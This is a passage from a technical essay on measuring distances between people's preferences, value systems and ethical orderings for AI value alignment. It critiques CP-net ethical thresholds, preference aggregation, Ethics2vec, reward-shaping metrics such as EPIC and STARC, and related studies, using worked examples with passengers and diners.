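| Coherence for each value, PbMORL | 0.863, 0.920 | 0.884, 0.750, 0.649 |
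| Conciseness, new method | 0.049 | 0.044 |

In the car test, the new method was only slightly better than PbMORL at predicting people's preferences, but much better at learning what they meant by safety and comfort. Even so, its grounding for comfort contradicted a quarter of people's answers.

The groups were not very distinct. In both tests, the two most similar groups disagreed about less than 5% of the pairs, and sometimes two groups with different value systems ended up with the same policy. The objective does little to prevent this because it divides by conciseness plus 1, and when conciseness is this small, the divisor barely changes. The objective adapts the Ray-Turi index, a clustering measure that divides by conciseness alone. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues added the 1 because conciseness can be zero and because they cared more about representativeness.

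The change affects which method performs best. With the original divisor, the average results in the firefighter test give about 0.65 for the new method and 0.52 for the group's older method, which always found just two groups. Lower is better, so the older method would do better in that test, but not in the car test.

The method would also give wrong results for Maya and Tom. Their answers to "which option is safer?" contradict each other, so the shared grounding has to be wrong about one of them, which lowers coherence. But the method groups people only by their overall preferences, and Maya and Tom choose alike, so they would probably end up in the same group with the same weights. If the shared grounding treats the self-driving car as the safe option, the method would infer that Tom cares most about safety.

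The simulations couldn't show how often such mistakes happen, because everybody in them had the same grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list separate groundings for different people as future work.

Even when people share a grounding, the distance between their weights isn't fixed. As with personalised reward models such as LoRe, rescaling the scores for one value changes this distance without changing any predicted choice, even if the weights must add up to 1. In the firefighter test, the networks' design keeps each reward between −1 and 1, and in the car test the limits are −100 and 100. These limits help set the scale, but they aren't based on people's values.

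Conciseness avoids this problem by comparing the orderings that the value systems produce instead of their weights, but that makes it a distance between predicted choices.

### What accepting a rule reveals

Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, infers people's weights from the automated decision rules they accept. His simplest case is a car that must decide whether to brake for an object that could be a pedestrian or a bag. The car calculates a score for each object and brakes if the score exceeds a threshold. Braking for a bag is a false positive, and failing to brake for a pedestrian is a false negative. If these mistakes cost L_FP and L_FN, the average loss is

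L_FP × FPR × P_N + L_FN × (1 − TPR) × P_P.

FPR is the share of bags for which the car brakes, TPR is the share of pedestrians for which it brakes, and P_N and P_P are the proportions of bags and pedestrians. At the best threshold, a small change makes no difference to the loss, so its derivative is zero. Rearranging gives

L_FP / L_FN = (dTPR/dFPR) × P_P / P_N.

An observer can estimate everything on the right by watching the car, without knowing what its designers intended.

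For example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 objects on a desert road are pedestrians and the rest are bags. Lowering the threshold slightly would make the car brake for another 0.1% of the pedestrians and another 1% of the bags, or 0.1 more pedestrians and 99 more needless stops. If the designers considered the existing threshold optimal, they treated one pedestrian as worth 990 needless stops.

Bontempi imagines a car trained in the Arizona desert and then used in Naples. If 1,000 of 10,000 objects there are pedestrians and the car makes errors at the same rates, the same change would spare one pedestrian for 90 needless stops. He concludes that an Italian driver who accepts the car implicitly gives human life less weight than its designers did.

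This conclusion requires that people accept only rules they consider optimal, which is usually false. Most people can only accept or reject a product as it is, so accepting it shows only that they prefer it to the alternative. Suppose that, per 10,000 objects, the car in Naples misses 20 pedestrians and makes 900 needless stops, while the driver would miss 50 pedestrians and make 300 needless stops. The car misses 30 fewer pedestrians but makes 600 more needless stops, so if she accepts it, she thinks avoiding each miss is worth at least 20 needless stops. Somebody who thought it was worth 10,000 would also accept the car, but would wish that it braked more often.

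The assumption is more reasonable if people can adjust the threshold freely and know what each setting does. A driver who rejects both a slightly more cautious setting and a slightly less cautious one has revealed upper and lower limits on her weights. Without such a choice, Bontempi's calculation is more useful as information for the user. She can learn from it that the car behaves as if a pedestrian were worth 90 needless stops, and decide whether she agrees.

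Bontempi tested the method only in simulations. He gave 20 agents different ratios of L_FP to L_FN, set each agent's threshold to the optimum for its ratio, and recovered the ratios from the agents' behaviour. This shows that the calculation works when the agents' decision rule is optimal.

He also extended the method to rules that choose a speed, with one weight on the risk of an accident and another on the risk of arriving late. At an optimal speed, a small change in speed raises one weighted risk as much as it lowers the other. He compared ten speed rules for a 250-kilometre drive in four hours, but he didn't derive them from known weights, so he had nothing to check the results against.

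His printed formula for w₁/w₂ also contains a mistake. It adds up the ratio of the two effects at each time step, although his previous equation requires dividing one total by the other. With four identical time steps, the printed formula makes the ratio four times too large. With more than two risks, his equation for the whole trip constrains the weights but no longer determines them.

Bontempi compares agents by representing each one as a point whose coordinates are the rates at which TPR and FPR change with the threshold. The distance between these points can be misleading, because two cars that brake in exactly the same situations get different coordinates if one scores objects from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 100. Comparing the ratios of L_FP to L_FN would avoid this.

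### People's judgements of similarity

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) recruited 400 participants through the survey platform Prolific and used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver.

Half of the participants rated how similar pairs of actions were, from 0 to 100. Each judged 140 pairs, so each of the 1,225 possible pairs received more than 20 ratings. The other 200 participants rated the actions on ten qualities, including morality, honesty, fairness and difficulty, with 20 people for each quality. Wynn and colleagues averaged the ratings in both surveys.

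They then tested whether human-like ideas of similarity help a program learn human values. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of several actions and received the average human rating of that action, with random noise added. It used a table of similarities to generalise, so if stealing a quarter earned a low rating, it predicted low ratings for similar actions. After learning from 25 of the actions, it chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

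With the human similarity table, the program's choices during learning had an average morality rating of 80, and about 38 of the 1,000 choices were bad, meaning people had rated them below 50. With a table based on the length of the descriptions, the average was 44, and 594 choices were bad. On the unfamiliar actions, the program made 18 bad choices with the human table and 438 with the length-based table.

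Wynn and colleagues also took similarity tables from 20 language models. The correlation between a model's table and the human one ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Models with more human-like tables tended to do better on unfamiliar actions, with a correlation of 0.63 for morality. Difficulty was an exception, with a correlation of −0.24. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because what people find difficult depends on their own abilities.

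The study reports p-values below 0.0001 for most results, including some correlations of only 0.13. With 20 models, such a weak correlation wouldn't be significant, so the calculation seems to count the 100 runs for each model as independent. The larger correlations are more convincing.

These ratings measure distances between actions. Comparing two similarity tables gives a distance between two ways of seeing the actions, which is closer to a distance between groundings than to one between value systems. Wynn and colleagues averaged over people, so their results show how far a model is from the average participant, but not how far participants are from each other.

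Researchers could compare two people's tables in the same way, without asking them about values by name. Suppose Maya and Tom also rate a train, which both consider safe, and a motorbike, which both consider free. Maya would probably rate the self-driving car as more like the train, and Tom as more like the motorbike. The train and the motorbike are necessary because Maya and Tom could give the same rating if they compared only the two original options. The main obstacle is that a complete table for 50 actions would require almost nine times as many ratings from each person as Wynn and colleagues collected.

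### People's judgements about breaking a rule

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* uses the rule against cutting in line to study why people accept some exceptions to a rule. The researchers recruited 407 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. The study's 25 scenarios included a diner who needs a new spoon, someone who is about to vomit and a passenger whose flight leaves in 20 minutes.

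Participants said whether cutting in line was acceptable. They also estimated how it would affect the person cutting, people at different places in the line, and everyone in the line together, on a scale from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off). Finally, they answered a question about what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in line.

People disagreed more about some scenarios than others, and no simple rule explained their opinions. One candidate was that people may cut in line if they don't want the main service, so a diner could cut to ask for a spoon but not to order a sandwich. This rule didn't account for the variation. Of all the estimates, the one about everyone cutting in line was most strongly related to people's verdicts. The benefit to the person cutting seemed to make no difference.

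Verdicts also differed between the airport and the other two places. But the reasons for cutting differed too, so the difference in verdicts may come from the reasons rather than the place.

An ordinary CP-net can't represent this process, because every feature in it is something a person has preferences about. The researchers therefore extended CP-nets to SEP-nets, which have three kinds of variables. Scenario variables describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for cutting. Evaluation variables hold the person's estimates, such as the effect on the first person in line. Preference variables hold the verdict, which can depend on both. A direct link from the scenario to the verdict represents applying a rule quickly, and a link through the evaluations represents thinking more carefully. The journal version (2024) reports that the model predicted participants' judgements more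 accurately than standard machine learning methods.

The study doesn't define a distance between SEP-nets, and the distance between CP-nets doesn't suit them well. In a SEP-net, an outcome is comparable with others only if its evaluations match the person's own estimates. Suppose two people both accept cutting for a new spoon, but one estimates the effect on the first person in line as −10 and the other as −11. Each then ranks one pair of outcomes that the other leaves incomparable. With a penalty of 0.5 for each such pair, their distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. The distance would still be 0.5 if they had reached opposite verdicts. A better measure would compare their estimates and their verdicts separately, for the same reason that groundings and choices need separate distances.

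### Are preferences the right thing to compare?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences don't adequately represent values, which have what philosophers call thick content. For example, calling an act cruel both describes it and condemns it. A preference ranking that puts the act last records only the condemnation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit the systems' social roles, such as assistant, and that everyone affected has helped to negotiate.

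Maya and Tom have identical preferences but different values. A system doesn't need to know people's reasons if it only has to choose among familiar options, as in a car with two settings, but it does once the options change or people learn something new.

Another reply is that learning groundings as well as preferences can add the missing content. Groundings do separate Maya from Tom. But a grounding only ranks or scores behaviour, so it may show that Maya considers the self-driving car safe without showing that her opinion depends on accident statistics. The estimates in the line-cutting study come closer to recording people's reasons, although the researchers chose in advance which estimates to ask for.

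The alternative that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, a standard for assistants, also requires comparison, because it has to distinguish better behaviour from worse, or permitted behaviour from forbidden. Their argument therefore seems to be a stronger objection to treating preferences as the ultimate standard than to measuring how far someone's preferences are from a standard.

They also object that numerical utilities put all values on a common scale, when some values may be incommensurable. Bontempi gives the example of a patient's life and the cost of treatment. His method relies on the fact that any rule for such decisions implies a trade-off, even if its designers don't state one. But people who accept a rule may not believe in the particular trade-off it implies. They might consider a wide range of thresholds acceptable and have no view about which is best.

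Slightly improving one of two options can show whether someone is indifferent between them or has no view. An indifferent person should then choose the improved option, while someone with no view may still be unable to decide. A single set of weights can't represent having no view, because it always gives the two options either different totals or a tie, which represents indifference.

A range of weights can represent incomparable options. Suppose a person's weight on safety could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, with the rest on freedom, and they prefer one option to another only if it has the higher total for every weight in that range. If the weight on safety is 0.7, a perfectly safe option with no freedom scores 0.7 and a perfectly free option with no safety scores 0.3. If the weight is 0.4, the safe option scores 0.4 and the free one 0.6. Neither has the higher total for every weight, so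 the two are incomparable. They remain incomparable if the free option's freedom score rises from 1 to 1.1, even though the improved version is better than the original for every weight.

The result is a partial order, so the Kendall distance with a penalty for missing comparisons still applies. Distances between people can therefore be measured even when some values are incommensurable, though incommensurability is a reason against measuring those distances as differences between exact weights.

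Some people refuse certain trade-offs altogether. Ordinary weights can't express the belief that no saving in time could justify endangering a child, because a large enough saving would outweigh the danger. Hard constraints suit both this belief and deontological ethics better. Two people may rank all the permitted options identically but still forbid different things, and a distance that compares only their rankings would miss this difference.

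## Checking a person's preferences against an ethical ordering

Loreggia and colleagues developed their distance so that a system could decide how freely to act on a person's preferences. They introduced this use in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), and Rossi and Mattei describe the steps. The system needs one CP-net for the person's preferences and another for the ethical principles. It also needs a CP-net threshold for the distance between the two CP-nets and a decision threshold for the distance between individual options.

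1. The system estimates the distance between the CP-nets with a fast formula such as O-CPD.
2. If this distance is within the CP-net threshold, the system chooses the person's favourite option.
3. If not, the system goes down the person's ordering until it finds an option close enough to the ethically best one. The decision threshold sets how close that is.

Rossi and Mattei write that the system could either suggest such a compromise or enforce it.

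As an example, suppose a car ride has four features, and the ethical CP-net always ranks the first value of each above the second.

| Feature | Ethically better | Ethically worse |
|---|---|---|
| Road | main road | back streets |
| Car | electric | petrol |
| Company | shared | alone |
| Animals | stops for them | doesn't stop |

Omar always prefers the ethically worse value, so his distance from the ethical CP-net is 1 and the system has to look for a compromise. Rossi and Mattei don't specify how to measure the distance between two options. The simplest way is to count the features on which the options differ. If the decision threshold is two features, Omar has to give way on two of the four features. There are six ways to do this, and three of the resulting rides stop for animals. His CP-net doesn't rank any of the six above another, so the order in which the program checks them determines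 which one he gets.

### How much does the person give up?

The 2018 abstract reports an experiment in which the quality of decisions, judged by the person's own preferences, "does not significantly degrade" when the decisions conform to the ethical principles, but it gives no figures. Loreggia and colleagues repeated the claim in *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*.

Any such result depends heavily on the decision threshold. Suppose the person's CP-net and the ethical one are both random, as in the group's other simulations, and every person has to go through step 3. With four two-valued features, the person's favourite option and the ethically best one then agree on each feature half the time.

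| Decision threshold (features) | People who keep their favourite | Average number of features conceded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 2 |
| 1 | 31% | 1.06 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 94% | 0.06 |

With a threshold of two, people concede less than half a feature on average, which could well count as no significant loss. But the system would also accept options that are ethically worse on half of their features. A small loss to the person is a good result only if the decisions also become much more ethical, and the abstract doesn't report how much more ethical they become.

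The procedure also depends on assumptions that no such experiment can test: that there is one ethical ordering to compare people with, that this ordering and a person's preferences can be expressed in the same formalism, that the distance between them measures how serious an ethical deviation is, and that a threshold can separate acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones.

### Whose ethical ordering?

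Rossi and Mattei ask who should choose the principles, since these differ between cultures and change over time. They also question whether human values suit machines, which have abilities that people lack but feel no guilt or empathy. In *Modeling and Reasoning with Preferences and Ethical Priorities in AI Systems*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues hold that AI systems should follow the same principles a human would.

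A designer could avoid choosing the principles alone by combining many people's orderings, and distance offers a way to do this. The Kemeny median is the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance from everybody's rankings. If there are only two options, it follows the majority. With three or more, there may be several medians. Suppose three people rank options x, y and z as follows:

- x ≻ y ≻ z
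- y ≻ z ≻ x
- z ≻ x ≻ y

Each of these rankings is at distance 2 from both others, so its total distance is 4. The other three possible rankings each have a total of 5. The method therefore produces three equally good "ethical orderings" that contradict each other. Dwork and colleagues also showed in 2001 that finding a Kemeny median is intractable in general.

O-CPD simplifies the calculation by adding a fixed amount for each row on which two CP-nets differ. Once everybody's tables have the same parents, the CP-net closest to the whole group takes the majority's preference in each row. Loreggia and colleagues use this in *On the Distance Between CP-nets* to justify a voting rule called sequential plurality, in which people vote on the first feature, then on the second given the result of the first vote, and so on. The winner is the option everybody would like best if their CP-nets were changed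 as little as possible to make them all the same. Justifying a voting rule in this way is called distance rationalisation.

Loreggia and colleagues claim that the result also holds if the members of the nearest group only have to share a favourite, but this seems wrong. Suppose eleven diners choose a main course and then a wine. Six prefer fish and five prefer meat. With fish, six want white wine and five want red, while everybody wants red with meat. The vote elects fish with white. In O-CPD, reversing a row about the main course counts 4 and reversing one about the wine counts 1. Making fish with white everybody's favourite takes five reversals of each kind, for a total of 25. Making meat with red everybody's favourite takes six reversals about the main course and none about the wine, for a total of 24. The nearest group with a shared favourite therefore prefers meat with red, not the fish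 with white that the vote elects, so the consensus depends on how agreement is defined.

Following the majority in every row can also produce preferences that nobody has. Three diners have these preferences about wine:

- The first always wants white.
- The second wants white with fish and red with meat.
- The third wants white in summer and red in winter.

The majority, at least two of the diners, wants white except with meat in winter. The majority's preference therefore depends on both the main course and the season, although no single diner's preference depends on both. If ten people each made their choice of wine depend on a different feature, the shared table could need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows.

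*Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets* measures disagreement by counting swaps, and has the same difficulty. The best consensus table can be exponentially larger than the tables it combines, so no fast method can always produce it. A simple substitute is the CP-net of whichever person has the smallest total disagreement with the others. The triangle inequality guarantees that this total is at most twice that of the best consensus. At least one person is no further from the best consensus than average, and their distance from anyone else is at most their own distance from the consensus plus the other person's.

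Ali and colleagues proved a better guarantee for people whose preference about each feature depends on at most one other feature: the total is at most 4/3 of the smallest possible one. The wine example reaches this limit, because the majority's table disagrees with the diners three times in all, while any one diner's table disagrees four times.

Distance can also combine people's value systems. Suppose three people give safety weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, with the rest on freedom. One could choose the shared weight w that minimises

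|w − 0.9|ᵖ + |w − 0.8|ᵖ + |w − 0.2|ᵖ.

When the exponent p is 1, the formula minimises the total difference. As p grows, the largest difference matters more, and p = ∞ means minimising the largest difference alone. This p is unrelated to the penalty for missing comparisons.

| | Shared weight on safety | Total difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| p = ∞ | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

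If the third person's weight fell from 0.2 to 0, the result for p = 1 would stay at 0.8, but the result for p = ∞ would fall to 0.45. A small p protects the group from extremists, and a large p protects minorities from being ignored. The distances don't determine whether the third person is an extremist or a minority, which is an ethical question.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) learn a model of society's preferences and combine those preferences only when a particular dilemma arises, so they don't need a complete shared ordering. They built such a system for autonomous vehicles with data from 1.3 million people.

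All these methods summarise what people prefer. If most drivers would rather not stop for animals, a consensus based on their preferences will also favour not stopping. A shared ordering can therefore restrain an unusual individual but not the majority, which some ethical principles are meant to restrain.

### Putting both orderings in the same form

Laws and moral codes consist largely of duties, and CP-nets can represent some of these duties. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) translates a restricted logic of obligation and permission into CP-nets. All else equal, a situation ranks higher when people respect more of the rules.

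A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies once somebody has broken another rule. For example, a driver must not hit an animal, but one who does must report it. A CP-net can represent this with one row that ranks not hitting an animal above hitting one, and another that ranks reporting above not reporting if the driver has hit an animal. *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets* (Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to a more general kind of CP-net.

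This translation preserves the duties but not how serious they are. As with injuries and paint, a CP-net doesn't record which duty matters more, so breaking only a parking rule can be incomparable with breaking only the rule against running people over.

Some of the researchers who proposed the distance have questioned whether preferences and ethics should share a formalism. Rossi and Mattei point out that a system might have written rules for its ethics but learn its goals from data, and ask how to measure the deviation between the two. Rossi and Loreggia (2019), in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, consider such a division, with machine learning handling preferences quickly and symbolic logic handling ethics more slowly. They compare it to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking.

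Kendall's distance depends only on how each side ranks pairs of options, so the two sides don't need to share a formalism. A program could draw 1,000 random pairs, use a neural network to predict which option the person prefers in each, apply the written rules to the same pairs, and count the conflicts. If both sides rank every pair, this estimates the distance with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Only shortcuts such as O-CPD, which avoid going through the pairs, need two CP-nets.

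Sampling random pairs is a poor way to find rare conflicts, though. If the two sides conflict on one pair in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. The exact distance would include that conflict, but the conflict would raise it by only 0.0001. This is a problem when a rare conflict is important.

### Is a larger distance a worse disagreement?

Two more passengers, Nora and Hugo, show how distance and ethical seriousness can come apart.

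Nora's preferences match the ethical CP-net, except that she would rather not stop for animals when she is in a shared electric car on the main road. She likes that combination best, so her favourite ride is one that doesn't stop for animals.

Hugo's favourite ride is the ethically best one. But if a ride is ethically worse on one feature, he prefers the ethically worse value for every feature further down the list. For example, if he has to take the back streets, he would rather go alone in a petrol car and not stop for animals.

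O-CPD compares Nora's and Hugo's preferences with the ethical CP-net by counting, for each row that differs, the pairs of rides whose order depends on that row. Their views about animals depend on the other three features, so animals must come last in the order of features.

| Feature | Rows | Pairs decided by each row | Rows Nora reverses | Rows Hugo reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
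| Car | 2 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Company | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Animals | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

There are 120 pairs of rides. Nora disagrees about one of them, so her distance from the ethical CP-net is 1/120, or about 0.008. Hugo disagrees about 16 + 12 + 7 = 35, so his distance is 35/120, or about 0.29. With a CP-net threshold of 0.1, the system would let Nora have the ride that doesn't stop for animals, but Hugo would fail the check even though he wants the ethically best ride.

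The exact Kendall distances, with a penalty of 0.5 for missing comparisons, are 0.06 for Nora and 0.46 for Hugo, so the result does not come from O-CPD's approximations.

The distance reflects a real disagreement between Hugo and the ethical CP-net about what to do when the best option is unavailable. If roadworks close the main road, Nora will choose the most ethical of the remaining rides, and Hugo will choose the least ethical. Duties that apply after somebody has broken a rule concern similar situations. The disagreement is a good reason to be suspicious of Hugo's CP-net if a system will act on his preferences for years while the available options change. The distance is less useful for deciding about one ride when every option is available, because then only the favourite matters.

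The 2018 procedure uses the distance for this kind of single decision, and its two checks work badly together. Hugo fails the CP-net check, so the system goes down his ordering, but it immediately accepts his favourite because that is the ethically best ride. His high distance therefore has no consequences. Nora passes the check because her distance is low, so the system never examines her favourite.

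In general, the CP-net check can only change the outcome by allowing options that the decision threshold would reject. Dropping the check and applying the threshold to everybody would therefore be at least as strict. It would also save work, since finding the best option in a CP-net without cycles is easy.

On every ride, Nora would use the freedom that the CP-net check gives her. This weakens one possible defence of the check, that someone whose judgement is sound overall should have some freedom in individual choices, as an experienced doctor does.

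Dropping the check alone wouldn't solve the problem with Nora. Her favourite differs from the ethically best ride on only one feature, so a decision threshold of one would accept it, and a threshold of zero would force everyone to take the same ride. The distance between options would have to weight animals more heavily than the choice of car, just as the distance between orderings needs weights to distinguish injuries from paint.

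People could also exploit the CP-net check. Someone who wants a particular ride can copy the ethical CP-net except in the rows that determine their favourite. With a threshold of 0.1, a passenger who accepts the main road and the electric car can choose freely whether to share the car and whether to stop for animals. Reversing the two relevant rows gives a count of 4 + 1 = 5 and a distance of only 0.04.

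### Where to put the threshold

Any CP-net threshold that stops Nora also stops Hugo. Even when a threshold could separate the people who should be stopped from those who shouldn't, its effect depends on choices unrelated to ethics.

A hypothetical person, Petra, never wants to stop for animals but otherwise agrees with the ethical CP-net. None of her preferences depends on another feature, so O-CPD may use the features in any order. Her distance is 8/120 (about 0.07) if animals come last and 64/120 (about 0.53) if they come first. With a threshold of 0.1, she is accepted only if animals come last.

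The distance also depends on which features are listed. Suppose a designer adds the colour of the car, which everyone agrees on, and puts it first in the order. With animals still last, Petra's distance falls from 0.07 to 16/496, or 0.03. A system with a threshold of 0.05 would then accept her because the designer added colour. The exact Kendall distance falls less, from 0.32 to 0.29.

Errors in CPMetric's distance estimates could put a person on the wrong side of the threshold. A distance learned from choices has no fixed scale, so a limit of 0.1 has no meaning until someone sets the scale.

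Thresholds also create a sharp boundary, so two people with nearly identical preferences can be treated differently. With a CP-net threshold of 0.1, somebody at a distance of 0.099 gets whatever they like best, while somebody at 0.101 may have to give up several features.

A threshold would be easier to defend if it were based on judgements about actual cases. A panel could decide whether each of 200 people's preferences are acceptable, without seeing the distances. The designers could then count how many people with acceptable preferences each threshold would stop, and how many with unacceptable preferences it would let through. Nobody seems to have done this for CP-nets. The panel's answers would also test the distance itself. If the people with acceptable preferences were often further away than those with unacceptable ones, as with Hugo and Nora, the designers would know they needed a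 different distance rather than a different threshold.

The right balance between the two kinds of mistake depends on what the system does with the result. Wrongly stopping somebody does little harm if the system only suggests an alternative that the person can decline. It does more harm if the system enforces the alternative, or if the person has no time to object.

Rossi and Mattei also raise the problem of combining several systems that each stay within their own limits. Suppose one system chooses the road and the car, while another decides whether to share the car and whether to stop for animals. If each may depart from the ethically best ride on one feature, the whole ride can depart from it on two. A limit for the whole ride therefore has to be divided among the systems, or one of them has to check the combined result.

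### Giving ethics strict priority

*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* states that ethical principles should override preferences when the two conflict. The threshold procedure only partly follows this rule, because it allows small conflicts. To follow it fully, the system would use strict priority, discarding every option that is ethically worse than another available option and then choosing the person's favourite from the rest.

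With the CP-nets in this research, strict priority leaves people no choice. If a CP-net has no cycles and ranks the values in every row, one option is better than all the others. The system would therefore give everybody a shared electric car that takes the main road and stops for animals.

Strict priority works better when the ethical principles cover only what matters ethically. Suppose they require only that the car stop for animals, which leaves eight possible rides. Nora, Hugo and Petra each get their favorite of the eight, a shared electric car that takes the main road and stops for animals. Omar gets a petrol car to himself on the back streets, but it stops for animals. The system doesn't need a distance or a threshold to reach these results.

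If there are several principles, somebody has to decide which come first. Constraint hierarchies, an established tool for this, sort rules into levels of importance. *A Soft Constraint-Based Framework for Ethical Reasoning* ranks possible solutions separately at each of three levels of norms. Designers usually fix the order of the levels in advance, but this framework works through all the possible partial orders. A designer could use this to check whether a decision depends on which norms come first.

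Strict priority has the same drawback as LP-trees, because the smallest ethical improvement outweighs any loss to the person. A threshold avoids such sacrifices by allowing small deviations. Thresholds are therefore better for principles that allow trade-offs, such as reducing emissions, while strict priority is better for a short list of things the system must never do.

### Learning the limits from examples

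Ethical principles are difficult to write down in any formalism, so Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019) had a system learn them from examples. As Rossi and Mattei explain, the system is a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. A film recommender, for instance, observes a user's profile, suggests a film and receives a rating. Before the system starts, a teacher gives it examples of correct and incorrect behaviour. A parent might list some films a child may watch and some the child may not.

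The system learns one policy from the rewards and another from the teacher's examples. A parameter sets how much weight each policy gets, so the system can follow only the examples, only the child's ratings, or a mix of the two.

Between the extremes, a high enough reward can outweigh the examples. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system adds two scores for each film, one for the predicted rating and one for how well the film fits the parent's examples.

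| | Predicted rating | Fit with the examples | Total, 30% weight on examples | Total, 40% weight on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror film | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cartoon | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The system recommends the horror film when the weight is 30% and the cartoon when it is 40%. The parent would have to know this to choose a sensible weight, and even at 40% the system could still recommend a horror film that the child liked even more. The weight therefore causes much the same difficulty as a threshold. A parent who wants to rule out horror films entirely needs the extreme setting, or a separate rule that removes forbidden films before the system compares the rest.

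A later project led by Noothigattu extended the approach to tasks with many steps. It uses several policies, and another bandit learns how to blend them as the task proceeds.

Both this approach and the CP-net procedure keep preferences and ethical limits separate, which Rossi and Loreggia see as an advantage. Different people can then supply each one, so the parent can set the limits while the child's ratings determine the choice within them. If the parent's and the child's answers were mixed in a single set of training data, it would be hard to change one without affecting the other.

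A parent who teaches the system by example also doesn't have to rank all films or say how bad one forbidden film is compared with another. In the car example, a teacher could mark Nora's favourite ride as forbidden no matter how closely the rest of her CP-net matched the ethical one.

But one example is not enough to determine the rule. The system might learn that cars must always stop for animals, or only that shared electric cars on the main road must. Both rules fit the example, but only the first requires Petra's car to stop if roadworks force her onto the back streets. The teacher would have to think of the relevant cases beforehand and include rides on other roads and in other cars. An ethical CP-net already covers those cases, because a single line in it ranks stopping above not stopping on every ride.

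## When a small distance guarantees an acceptable decision

A limit on distance protects people only if a small distance leads to acceptable decisions. If two preference structures are close, a decision based on one should cause little regret when judged by the other.

A small Kendall's distance doesn't guarantee an acceptable decision. Suppose an ethical standard gives one of 100 options a score of 1 and the other 99 scores close to 0. A person whose ranking swaps only the top two options disagrees with the standard about one of 4,950 pairs, so the distance is about 0.0002. But their favourite option scores close to 0, which the distance doesn't reflect because it depends only on the order of the options, not their scores.

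With numerical scores, a guarantee is easy to prove. Let E(x) be the ethical score of option x and P(x) the person's score, and suppose the two never differ by more than e. If a is the ethically best option and b is the person's favourite, then

E(a) ≤ P(a) + e ≤ P(b) + e ≤ E(b) + 2e.

The middle step holds because the person likes b at least as much as a. The regret, E(a) − E(b), is therefore at most 2e. This argument requires a limit on the largest difference between the two scores. If only the average difference is small, the scores could still be far apart for one option, and that option could be the person's favourite.

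### Distances between reward functions

Researchers have worked out such guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn reward. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average, with rewards t steps in the future multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. A reward function is therefore a preference structure that ranks policies by J.

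Subtracting one reward function from another says little about how their rankings differ. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that R and 100R rank all policies identically, however far apart their values are. A tiny reward function and its negative have almost the same values but rank policies in opposite ways. Three kinds of change leave the ranking as it was:

- multiplying all rewards by a positive constant;
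- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state;
- redistributing reward among the states an action can lead to, while keeping the action's expected reward the same. This includes any change to the rewards for transitions that can't happen.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 on the motorway and 0 elsewhere. Shaping then gives a car 9 extra points for entering the motorway, −1 for each step it stays there and −10 for leaving. If the car enters at once, stays for one step and then leaves, its discounted total from shaping is 9 − 0.9 − 8.1 = 0 points. Every other route from the same starting point also totals 0, so the shaping can't change which route is best.

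Two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other, so a distance between reward functions should ignore all three.

### EPIC

The first such distance was EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It first replaces each reward function with a version that contains no shaping:

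C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E is the average over random states S and S′ and a random action A. If shaping raises the reward for entering s′, it lowers the rewards for leaving s′ by a matching amount, so the effects cancel in this formula. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

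Gleave and colleagues wanted to detect disagreements that, like Hugo's with the ethical CP-net, affect behaviour only when the best option is unavailable.

They also proved a limit on regret. If a program follows the best policy for another reward function instead of the best policy for R, its regret by R is at most

16K × ‖R‖ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the rewards. K is the largest factor by which either policy makes some transition more often than it appears in the collection EPIC uses. If a policy makes a transition that isn't in the collection at all, no K is large enough and there is no guarantee.

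### STARC and its regret bound

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics compare two reward functions in three steps. The first step removes shaping and redistribution, for example by replacing each reward with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the possible next states S′, where V is the expected total reward from a state under some fixed policy. The second step divides the result by its size, which removes differences of scale. The third measures the distance between the two standardised reward functions. In the version that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats as standard, this is half the straight-line distance, so it lies between 0 and 1.

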